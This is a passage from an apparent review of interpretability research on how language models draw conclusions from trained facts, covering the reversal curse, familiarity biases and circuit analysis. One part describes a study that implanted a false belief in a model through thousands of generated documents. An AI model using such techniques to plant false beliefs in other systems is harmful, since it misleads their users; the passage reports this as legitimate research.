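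OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to next-word prediction. Unwritten reasoning improved as the perplexity of the base model (the model before fine-tuning) fell. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a lower value means better prediction. Some changes to the models' design also helped. None of these tests shows whether newer models find bridges earlier or have learned more direct links.

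## Drawing consequences from a newly learned fact

Suppose a model learns during training that a hurricane hit Peter's town, and a user later asks whether the school there is open. The prompt doesn't mention the hurricane, so the model has to retrieve that fact from its weights before it can draw a conclusion from it.

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) fine-tuned the open model OLMo-7b on 20 facts about invented people, such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model then completed "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese", although the new training data didn't mention languages. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the prompt doesn't contain the fact needed to complete it.

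For each question, the researchers ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave them. A rank of 0 means the right answer came first, and guessing would average 9.5. On the language questions, the right answer had an average rank of 0.00. In a second set of questions, the new fact supplied the second step instead of the first. After training on "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the model had to complete "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple is". To do so, it needed a fact from its earlier training, that the temple is in Tokyo. The right name had an average rank of 1.80 on these questions.

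### Storing, finding and processing a fact

Feng and colleagues propose that three groups of components work together to produce such answers. They call the three groups together extractive structures.

- Informative components store the new fact as changes to their weights. In the example, they lead from "John Doe" to "Tokyo".
- Upstream components process the prompt so that the informative components receive the right input, here a representation of John Doe.
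- Downstream components process the result, leading from "Tokyo" to "Japanese".

Only the informative components have to change in an important way during fine-tuning. The other two groups can do what they did before.

To find each group, the researchers compared the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Let R be the log probability of the right answer. For a component C,

informative score = R(new weights in C, old weights elsewhere) − R(old weights everywhere)

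Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is −3.0 in the original model and −2.2 when one MLP layer has its new weights. The score is 0.8, so that layer's changes alone make the right answer about 2.2 times as probable.

The downstream score measures the effect of C's output when C has its old weights but receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. If this output makes the right answer more likely, C can process the new information. The upstream score compares how much removing C's output hurts the answer when the later layers have the new weights and when they have the old ones. A component that matters more with the new weights probably helps to look up the new fact. Computing all these scores exactly would take a huge number of runs, so the researchers estimated them from derivatives.

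For the language questions, the informative components were mainly early and middle MLP layers at the tokens of the person's name, and the downstream components were later MLP layers and attention heads at the last token. For the mayor questions, the upstream components were early and middle MLP layers at the landmark's name, and late MLP layers at the last token stored the new fact. Late attention heads also seemed to store some of it, although researchers usually look for stored facts in MLP layers.

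### Why early and late storage generalise differently

The scores are approximations, so Feng and colleagues tested them by freezing some of the model's 32 layers, which prevents fine-tuning from changing their weights. The table shows the average rank of the right answer to each kind of question:

| Frozen layers | Language questions | Mayor questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
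| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts themselves perfectly unless all its layers were frozen. A model that can repeat a fact may therefore be unable to draw a particular conclusion from it.

As in other two-step questions, the bridge entity has to appear early enough for later layers to use it. If only the last eight layers store John Doe's home, "Tokyo" appears too late. The mayor questions need the new fact in the later layers instead, because the model has to get from the temple to Tokyo before it can use the new fact about Tokyo's mayor. The fine-tuning data doesn't indicate which kind of question will come later, and ordinary fine-tuning spreads each fact over both groups of layers.

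### Two routes to a trained fact

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, used another method to find where models retrieve new facts. They fine-tuned four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights on invented films, then had them complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They ran the original model, swapping in the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens or in chosen components. Swapping hidden states would not have isolated the component that retrieves the answer, because a new hidden state also overwrites everything that earlier layers put there.

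They found two routes, which they call enrichment and recall. In enrichment, the model adds the new information to the hidden states of the first actor's name, where later tokens can read it. In recall, the model retrieves the information at the last token, just before it answers. Using the fine-tuned weights at only these two places, the models did nearly as well as after full fine-tuning, but their accuracy was close to zero when they used those weights everywhere else. In some cases, one route alone was enough. The recall route was much stronger in the Gemma and Llama models than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

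The two places match the ones where Feng and colleagues found stored facts, which makes it less likely that either result comes from the method. Nief and colleagues asked only for the fact itself, so their experiment doesn't show which route supports further conclusions. The freezing results suggest that enrichment would be more useful for a question about Peter's town, because it would make the town's identity available at "Peter", with many layers left to use it. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most probable tokens, and most of their training sentences followed fixed templates. The same pattern appeared after training on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, but each route alone was weaker.

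### How pretraining could create the arrangement

Fine-tuning a model on where John Doe lives can help it infer other facts about him only if the training changes the weights in a form that the rest of the model can already use. Feng and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this when training text states a consequence of a fact they have already stored. For example, a model might store the city where a person lives and then be trained on text that states which language the person speaks. It could lower its loss by memorising the language separately or by learning to derive it from the stored city. The second method would also work for other people.

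If this explanation is right, the order of the training data should matter. To test this, the researchers invented a kind of implication that couldn't have been in the model's earlier training data. They assigned an animal to each of 20 cities and used made-up verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model first learned both the facts and their implications for 80 people. It then learned only the "dax" facts about 20 other people and was tested on the animals in the matching "wug" implications.

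The model did much better when the first stage presented the facts before their implications, or mixed the two together, than when all the implications came first. It had learned the sentences about the first 80 people equally well in each case. When the implications came first, the model had no stored cities from which to derive the animals, so it could only memorise the animals. It still generalised slightly, and the researchers suspect that another, unidentified mechanism also contributes.

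A second experiment tried to transplant the ability to derive animals from cities. The researchers calculated how the weights changed while the model learned the implications, after it already knew the facts. They then added this change to a copy of the model that had learned different pairings of people and cities, but nothing about the animals:

W(graft) = W(other facts) + [W(facts, then implications) − W(facts)]

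Here each W stands for all the weights of a model after the training named in brackets. Unlike the swaps by Nief and colleagues, this graft applies to every token. It improved the average rank of the right animal in the new pairings from 9.13 to 1.13, so the change in weights had recorded more than which person goes with which animal. Adding the change from a model trained on the implications alone gave a rank of 8.38. The successful graft also made the old animals more likely, with an average rank of 3.30, so the model had memorised some pairs as well as learning a rule.

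These experiments show that the arrangement can form in this way, but not that it did so in pretraining, because they used a short extra round of training instead. The effects depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B.

### Facts that support new learning

The answer to the language question follows almost certainly from John Doe's city and the model's existing knowledge. Damage after a hurricane is a less certain conclusion. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) studies conclusions of this weaker kind. For example, if Mary grew up in France and writes in French, a model should assume that French is her native language even if no text says so, though the assumption could be wrong.

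Researchers wanted to know which of a model's facts support new learning. They call these facts active, and call a fact inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. To tell them apart, they took a relation that models already know, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model to associate Paris with the crab, without mentioning continents, and tested whether it would also assign the crab to Munich. The sentences described emblems in an invented novel, so that the model wouldn't learn something false about the real Paris.

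The researchers did this with 70 relations, including the city where a company has its headquarters and a town's elevation, sorted into five bands. They used eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. All the models learned the training examples perfectly, but they differed greatly in how well they labelled new places, companies and so on.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's hidden states. For the continents, they took the hidden state at "Paris" in "Paris is located in", compressed it to 16 numbers, and trained the probe to predict "Europe". They scored the probe on places left out of its training, then subtracted the score it would get by always choosing the most common continent. They call the difference pre-linearity.

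Across the 70 relations, pre-linearity strongly predicted how well the new labels generalised, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model (1 is a perfect linear relationship). Recall of the original fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74.

Relations that a model recalls well also tend to be easy for a probe to read, so the researchers calculated partial correlations, which estimate what remains after accounting for another variable. With P for pre-linearity, G for generalisation and K for recall, the formula is

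r(P, G given K) = [r(P, G) − r(P, K) r(G, K)] / √[(1 − r(P, K)²)(1 − r(G, K)²)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.90 between pre-linearity and generalisation, 0.70 between recall and generalisation, and 0.60 between pre-linearity and recall. These numbers are invented, though the first two are typical of the study. After controlling for recall, the partial correlation between pre-linearity and generalisation is 0.84. After controlling for pre-linearity, the partial correlation between recall and generalisation is only 0.46. The study's actual partial correlations were 0.79 to 0.86 for pre-linearity and 0.40 to 0.58 for recall.

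The correlation with pre-linearity also held, at 0.70 to 0.82, when the researchers controlled together for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the places or other subjects appear in a large collection of text. In the model they used to test other labels, replacing the animals with artefacts, events or other kinds of word made almost no difference.

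### What the mistakes reveal

Researchers can translate a model's mistakes back into the original relation. If the model labels Munich "zebra", it has treated Munich as if it were in Asia. Mehri and Schütze compared 37,571 such mistakes with several possible explanations, and split the credit for a mistake among all the explanations that predicted it.

The probe's three highest-ranked answers received credit for 21.5% of the mistakes. When the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its mistakes, the figure fell to 8.8%. The original model's three highest-ranked answers received credit for 11.5%, and for 7.3% after shuffling. So the models' mistakes tended to agree with the probe's answers, even on individual places. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on information that the probe can read, although the probe received credit for only about a fifth of the mistakes.

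None of this shows that linear readability causes generalisation. The probe and the fine-tuned model solve nearly the same problem, since both sort new places into the same groups after seeing examples, and some hidden states may make this sorting easy for any learner. The result is still informative, because fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights and could in principle have used facts that a linear probe can't read, but apparently it often didn't. Mehri and Schütze didn't intervene on the hidden states. A causal test would make a known relation harder to read from them, without damaging the model's recall of it, and then check whether new labels generalised less well.

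### Arbitrary labels and natural consequences

Arbitrary labels have the advantage that no earlier text can have linked Munich with a crab. But here the model has already learned the premise, that Munich is in Europe, and has to learn what follows from it, whereas in the hurricane example the premise is new and the model has already learned the usual consequences. The animal rule also has no exceptions, so a model that has grouped the places correctly can apply it to every European city. With a hurricane, the model would still have to infer whether a particular town escaped damage.

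Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, compared natural and arbitrary consequences. They fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data included both city and language for a fifth of the people and only the city for the rest. They repeated the experiment with mismatched languages, such as Japanese for people in Paris, and with unrelated pairs, such as a country and a programming language. The models had to rank ten candidate answers for each person whose second fact was missing.

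With the natural languages, the right answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. With the mismatched languages, the average ranged from 0.19 to 4.55, depending on the model, and with the unrelated pairs it ranged from 0.15 to 3.63. Only five of the ten candidates were ever correct for a given kind of question, so a model that had learned only which five could average about 2. The worst results therefore show little sign that the models learned the pairing. In the best cases, the models learned an arbitrary rule almost as well as a natural one, and from only a few people per group. The same ability can lead a model trained on several people who live in Paris and program in Java to infer falsely that another Parisian also programs in Java.

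Arbitrary labels thus capture one part of the task, extending a pattern to new cases that share a known property. They leave out how a model's existing knowledge of the consequence helps it. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) describe how such knowledge could help or mislead. They found that a linear map can convert a model's scores for someone's city of residence into its scores for their country. After a fact was updated, the model generalised correctly when the map matched real relationships and made errors when it didn't.

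*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) is a closer match to the hurricane example. The researchers taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, for instance that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To do this, they fine-tuned it on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with ordinary web pages. The model then applied the false temperature when it wrote code for an oven, described safety rules for a bakery, or estimated what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A method that edits selected weights directly mostly failed to produce these consequences. Varied documents also worked better than paraphrases of one description.

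These consequences follow naturally from the new premise, but some of them may have appeared in the training documents. These generated documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true, and that description included possible implications. For example, a document about hot ovens might already have mentioned extra safety rules. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove every document that states or hints at the consequence they want to test.

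### When the question runs the other way

A model can learn a fact and still fail to draw one of its simplest consequences. In *The Reversal Curse* (September 2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer with A when asked about B. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given a description, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had also put the description first. If they had put the name first, its accuracy was zero, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact didn't help, since they all kept the same order.

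GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. If the prompt stated a fact, however, GPT-4 could reverse it easily.

Next-word prediction offers a simple explanation, because training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A, but not A from B (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). As an early remedy, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text a second time, with its words in reverse order but names kept intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*).

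The problem persists in recent small models. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B still scored near 0% on reversed facts after ordinary next-word training. Its accuracy on invented celebrities rose to 45% when each training text began with a copy of the fact with some words masked for the model to fill in. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the masks never covered the name that the reversed question asks for. The model's hidden states for a fact and its reverse also remained far apart, which suggests it had stored two separate facts instead of one it could use in both directions.

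In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved models' ability to reverse facts without training them on the reversed versions. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", the same kind of data that helped small networks answer two-step questions. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, up from almost none. Neither study tested a leading model, so the results don't show how often current assistants still fail this way.

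The successful inferences about John Doe all follow the direction of training. The model learned to predict Tokyo from John Doe, and the question about his language also starts with John Doe. The inference about the hurricane could be harder. If every training sentence had the form "The hurricane hit Peter's town", the model would have learned to predict the town from the hurricane, but a question about the school starts with the town, and the model would have to get from there to the hurricane. The model would also learn that direction from reports that mention the town first, which may be one reason why varied documents work better than paraphrases.

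## Judging conclusions by familiarity instead of by the premise

A fact from training helped a model work out what language John Doe speaks, but such facts can also lead to wrong answers. Suppose a user writes "The hurricane turned out to sea and missed New Orleans" and asks whether it follows that New Orleans was damaged. It doesn't, but the model's training data includes many accounts of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded the city in 2005, and the model may accept the conclusion because of them. If the text had said that the hurricane hit New Orleans, the same model would have given the right answer without using the text.

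### Shortcuts in inference benchmarks

Benchmarks such as MNLI test whether a model can tell if a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build MNLI and a similar benchmark, SNLI, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of these three labels. One premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", and a worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as its contradiction.

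Adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, and many workers used similar tricks. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction, while general words such as "outdoors" pointed to entailment. Models given both the premise and the hypothesis benefited from the same clues. The best of the three models tested scored 93% on the items that the simple classifier got right and 73% on the rest.

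A model can also read the premise too superficially. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models accept any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. In MNLI's training data, this rule gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in only 261. They wrote new items where the rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" followed by "The doctor paid the actor". Either person could plausibly pay the other, so knowing about doctors and actors doesn't help.

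Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, mostly scored below 10% on these items, where guessing would give 50%. Given "The hurricane that missed Peter's town hit Maria's", such a model would conclude that the hurricane hit Peter's town.

These models learned their shortcuts from labelled examples. Large language models can attempt the task after seeing only a few examples in the prompt, so they have less chance to learn the habits of one benchmark's writers. But their general training can still give them other shortcuts.

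### The random-premise test

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B. To identify the hypotheses already familiar to each model, they first presented hypotheses such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas" without their premises and asked whether each was true, false or unknown.

They then replaced the main phrase of each premise with a random phrase that fit the same kinds of names. For example, the original premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis, but the altered premise "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't. After this change, a model should almost never answer that the hypothesis follows.

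GPT-3.5 gave this wrong answer for 41.3% of the familiar hypotheses and 18.8% of the others, so familiarity made the error 2.2 times as likely. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM, neither of which had been fine-tuned, so the bias can arise from next-word prediction alone. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its error rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

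A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail their hypotheses. These cases could explain much of the difference only if they were heavily concentrated among the familiar hypotheses. A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured familiarity by the model's own answer, not by searching its training text. A model might affirm a sentence that was not in its training text because the sentence sounds plausible.

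Changing the names gives more direct evidence that memory affects a model's judgments. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same holds for any other exporter and food. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names from news articles, and only 55.3% with common ones. The model had learned more about the common names, which apparently made it harder to judge a new statement about them.

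Replacing names with labels such as "location X" removes most of what a model could remember, but the model can still rely on how common the phrases are. With names replaced, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise's main phrase was rarer in books than the hypothesis's. This shortcut often works in ordinary text because specific terms tend to be rarer than the general terms they imply, as "sprint" is rarer than "run". It would correctly lead a model to infer that a storm that flattened a town also damaged it, but it would also lead the model to infer damage from a rare phrase that has nothing to do with damage.

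### New Orleans and an invented town

The hurricane example shows why a test should include invented places. Suppose a model accepts "The town was damaged last night" with these probabilities (all invented), where Velmora is a made-up town:

| Premise | New Orleans | Velmora |
|---|---|---|
| The hurricane hit the town last night. | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| The hurricane missed the town last night. | 0.80 | 0.10 |
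| A bakery opened in the town last night. | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Changing "hit" to "missed" lowers the probability by 0.80 for Velmora but by only 0.16 for New Orleans, so the model makes little use of the premise about New Orleans. A test that used only the first row would suggest instead that the model reasons slightly better about New Orleans.

The words "last night" are necessary because, without them, "New Orleans was damaged" is true whatever the premise says. A model that accepted it might have misunderstood the question rather than reasoned badly. The test also needs the second row because an invented name doesn't remove the general association between hurricanes and damage.

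### Validity and plausibility inside models

Researchers often use syllogisms to study the influence of belief more precisely. A syllogism is an argument about categories, with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, even if the premises are absurd. Researchers call it a content effect when the plausibility of a conclusion changes judgements of validity.

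Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms of all 64 classical types. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, when it answered immediately and when it wrote out its reasoning first:

| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
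| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. | Some dogs are canines. | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. | Some dogs are cats. | Yes | 61% | 93% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. | Some dogs are canines. | No | 68% | 87% |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. | No dogs are canines. | No | 98% | 100% |

The researchers measured the content effect separately for valid and invalid arguments, then took the average:

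content effect = ½ [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

Each term is the accuracy on that kind of syllogism. The effect was about 35 percentage points for immediate answers, and written reasoning reduced it to about 10. Across the ten models, it ranged from 6 to 42 points for immediate answers and from −1 to 15 with written reasoning.

The researchers then sorted arguments by whether the model classified them as valid, and single statements by whether it classified them as true. For each sorting, they subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's to find a direction, much as Lepori and colleagues did for likely and unlikely events. This gave one direction for validity and another for plausibility. In the late layers of two models, the cosine between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64. The cosines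 between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated distinctions, such as harmful versus harmless requests, were between −0.17 and 0.13.

Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction in certain late layers reversed many of the models' judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction had a similar effect on judgements of truth. Content effects also tended to be larger for models and prompts where the two directions were more similar.

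The two directions may instead be similar because both partly represent a readiness to give a positive answer, since the researchers recorded the hidden states just before the model answered "valid" or "true". Written reasoning also greatly reduced the content effect without making the directions significantly less similar, so their similarity can't fully explain the content effect. In another intervention, the researchers added a direction that separated the validity task from the plausibility task. This lowered Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 35 to 7 points but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so it must have introduced almost as many errors as it removed.

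Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the training text is responsible. People usually argue from premises they believe, so the text contains few valid arguments with false premises, and training on it does little to make a model separate validity from truth. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises earlier work that found that attention heads carrying beliefs can interfere with a circuit for syllogisms.

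### Logic without familiar conclusions

Models have to use the premises when the conclusion means nothing outside the problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies four models on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The symbol ¬ means "not", so C is true because B is false. If B were true as well, C would be false.

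The researchers ran both versions of each problem and copied hidden states from the first run into the second to see which ones restored the original answer. In early layers, the states at the truth values of A and B mattered most. In middle layers, it was the state at the end of the formula, and in late layers, the state at the end of the question. The information therefore seems to move forwards through the text in stages. Another experiment removed information about each part of the problem layer by layer. The stages came in the same order, even when the formula came before the facts.

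Some attention heads in the middle and late layers also attend from the formula or the question back to the words "True" and "False". When the researchers replaced the outputs of 64 such heads in Qwen3-14B with averages, the difference in probability between the right answer and the wrong one fell by 0.74. Doing the same to 64 heads with no identified role raised the difference by 0.04. The contrast was less clear in the Llama and Mistral models, and in Mistral even replacing the outputs of random heads did a lot of damage.

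This is good evidence that models can draw conclusions from stated facts. But the researchers analysed only problems that a model got right in both versions, which left about 35% to 40% of the problems for Llama and Mistral when the facts came first. The models also had no memorized answers to these problems that could compete with the premises, so we don't know whether the same heads would outweigh what a model has memorized about New Orleans.

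### Where the biases have shrunk

Content effects have nearly disappeared in some stronger models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of them with nonsense words such as "blargs". It compared each model's accuracy when logic and belief agree with its accuracy when they conflict. The difference was less than 2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6, all of which got at least 97% of the conflicting items right. It was 32 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 47 for Llama 3.2 3B.

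The large differences are harder to interpret. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable, so most of the items on which logic and belief "agree" are invalid, and most of the "conflicting" items are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would get 64 of the 82 agreeing items right but only 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, and would therefore appear to have a 52-point bias. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so its score may mostly reflect a tendency to answer "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem, because a model that always gave the same answer would have a content effect of zero.

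Sadhu and colleagues found, in their tests with invented names, that models can also hold on to a conclusion they reached earlier in the same conversation. In conversations about rules with exceptions, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when a new fact supported its current answer than when the fact defeated it. This gap fell to 1 point when the model wrote out its reasoning first. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but its gap in the same conversations was 67 points. GPT-5.1, which the researchers ran as a standard model, gave up a "yes" only 3.5% of the time when it should have.

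None of these studies repeats the random-premise test, and newer models have replaced the ones they cover. A model that can set its beliefs aside when asked about logical validity may still rely on them when the question is less explicit.

### When background knowledge belongs in the answer

People make similar mistakes. Psychologists found in 1983 that people often judge an invalid syllogism valid if its conclusion is true. A common explanation is that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slower, more deliberate one. Models benefit from writing out their reasoning, which fits this comparison, but models and people may make similar errors for different reasons.

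A stronger reply is that relying on background knowledge is often correct. McKenna and colleagues deliberately avoided questions that require knowledge of the world, but nobody can answer the question about Peter's town without it. Bayes' rule shows how the premise and background knowledge should combine:

odds of damage after the premise = odds before × P(premise | damage) / P(premise | no damage)

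Suppose the chance of storm damage on a given night in hurricane season is 20% for a low-lying town and 5% for a town on a hill (all numbers here are invented). If a report that a hurricane hit is 20 times as likely when there is damage as when there is none, it raises the probability of damage to 83% for the first town and 51% for the second. If a report that the hurricane missed is a tenth as likely when there is damage, it lowers the probabilities to about 2% and 0.5%. The low-lying town should always have the higher probability of damage, but the premise, here the report, should make a large difference in both places. A model that relies only on familiarity in effect treats every report as equally likely with or without damage.

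### Controls for a convincing test

A good test should keep the hypothesis the same and vary the premise. For "Velmora was damaged", the premises could include a direct hit, a near miss and an unrelated event. A model that only looks for shared words would give the same answer for "The hurricane hit Velmora and missed Tarnby" as for "The hurricane hit Tarnby and missed Velmora". Repeating the test with real towns would show how much remembered facts interfere.

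Plausible and implausible conclusions should be correct equally often. The organisers of a 2026 syllogism competition also built the content effect into the final score. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), they divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so a system couldn't win on accuracy alone if its answers depended heavily on plausibility.

Researchers should also check whether a classifier can predict the answers from the hypotheses alone. Deleting the items it gets right isn't a reliable fix. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other labels. They suggest balancing such clues across the labels instead.

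Small changes to a test can also affect its results. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that language models with strong benchmark scores often failed when the conditions changed slightly. In the study by Sadhu and colleagues, one Gemma 4 model seemed to have no bias towards its current answer, but a gap of 26 percentage points appeared when the researchers asked how the new fact affected the hypothesis before asking whether the hypothesis held.

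A test of defeasible inferences also needs premises that should change the answer only because of background knowledge, such as "Every building in Velmora is a concrete bunker". A model that had only learned to distinguish "hit" from "missed" would fail on these premises.

Interventions can then test whether the model uses the premise. Researchers could give the model a text in which the hurricane missed the town, replace the hidden state at "missed" with the one at "hit" from a matching text, and measure how much the probability it assigns to damage rises. If the probability rose sharply for Velmora but hardly at all for New Orleans, that would suggest the model can use the premise but relies on something else for the familiar city.

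## When different circuits explain the same behaviour

Suppose researchers switch off all but 50 of a model's attention heads, and the model still infers damage from a hurricane. Several studies from 2026 suggest that this result is not enough to conclude that those 50 heads compute the inference. Prakash and colleagues offered similar evidence for their 72 heads in the box task, and many claims to have found a mechanism rest on evidence of this kind.

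### How researchers extract a circuit

In a common practice task, a model has to work out who received a gift. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it should predict "Mary". Researchers treat the model as a network in which each attention head and MLP layer can affect every later one through the residual stream. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 32,500 such connections, and a circuit includes only some of them.

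Researchers can choose a circuit's connections by cutting them one at a time and measuring how much the model's answer changes, or by estimating all these effects at once from derivatives. They keep the connections with the largest effects. Other methods train an on/off switch for each connection, with a penalty for every switch that stays on.

A good circuit should be small, and removing it should destroy the behaviour. It should also reproduce the behaviour without the rest of the model, which researchers often measure as

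faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m is the average amount by which the model scores "Mary" above "John", and "nothing" means the model with every connection cut. In a made-up example, m is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 for nothing and 2.9 for the circuit, so faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, which many researchers accept as sufficient.

To cut a connection, researchers replace the signal it carries with zero, an average, or the signal from a different sentence. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the choice of sentence partly defines the task. If the other sentence replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to distinguish "Mary" from a name that wasn't in the original sentence, which is easier than distinguishing "Mary" from "John".

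### Two circuits that both work

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found one circuit for the gift task in GPT-2, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

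Either circuit would pass the usual tests, yet they share only 96 connections. Two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46.

The last row is puzzling because the model does no better than guessing once circuit A is removed, even though over 90% of circuit B remains and B can do the task alone. The 96 connections the two circuits share may be disproportionately important, or the rest of the model may interfere with B once A is gone.

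Further searches support the first explanation. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. But those 11 alone were enough to get over 90% of the answers right, and three of them were enough to get 86.7%. The three form a path from the input through the first MLP layer to one attention head, and from there to the output.

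This path supplies the head's values but not its queries or keys, so the head must give every word the same weight. It may simply lower the score of each name it receives, which would lower John's score more because his name occurs twice. If so, the path produces the right answer without using word order, and the full model may well do something more sophisticated.

Chen and colleagues argue that no single one of the three connections is essential. When they removed any one from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Without all three, they found no circuit that did the whole task with over 80% accuracy. They did find good circuits when they separated sentences that name the giver first from those that name the receiver first.

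Many circuits can explain the same behaviour partly because different sets of components can add up to the same effect. Suppose four components raise the score of "Mary" relative to "John" by 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the model needs a total of 7 to answer "Mary", the correct name. The first and last components are enough, and so are the middle two. With thousands of connections, the number of possible combinations is enormous. Chen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that several circuits with little overlap can produce the same behaviour.

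The overlap between circuits also depends on what they are required to do. With a different search method, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words. Some of the extra shared connections may be unrelated to gifts.

Each circuit affects the model's answers, so these results don't make circuits meaningless. But researchers should usually describe a circuit's heads as one set that can produce the answer, rather than as the heads that compute the inference.

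### Circuits that are too general or too particular

A circuit for the hurricane inference should contain mostly the same components whether the storm hits Peter's town or Maria's. It should also matter more for that inference than for adding numbers. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights each, on six tasks that included addition, the gift task, logic problems and school science questions.

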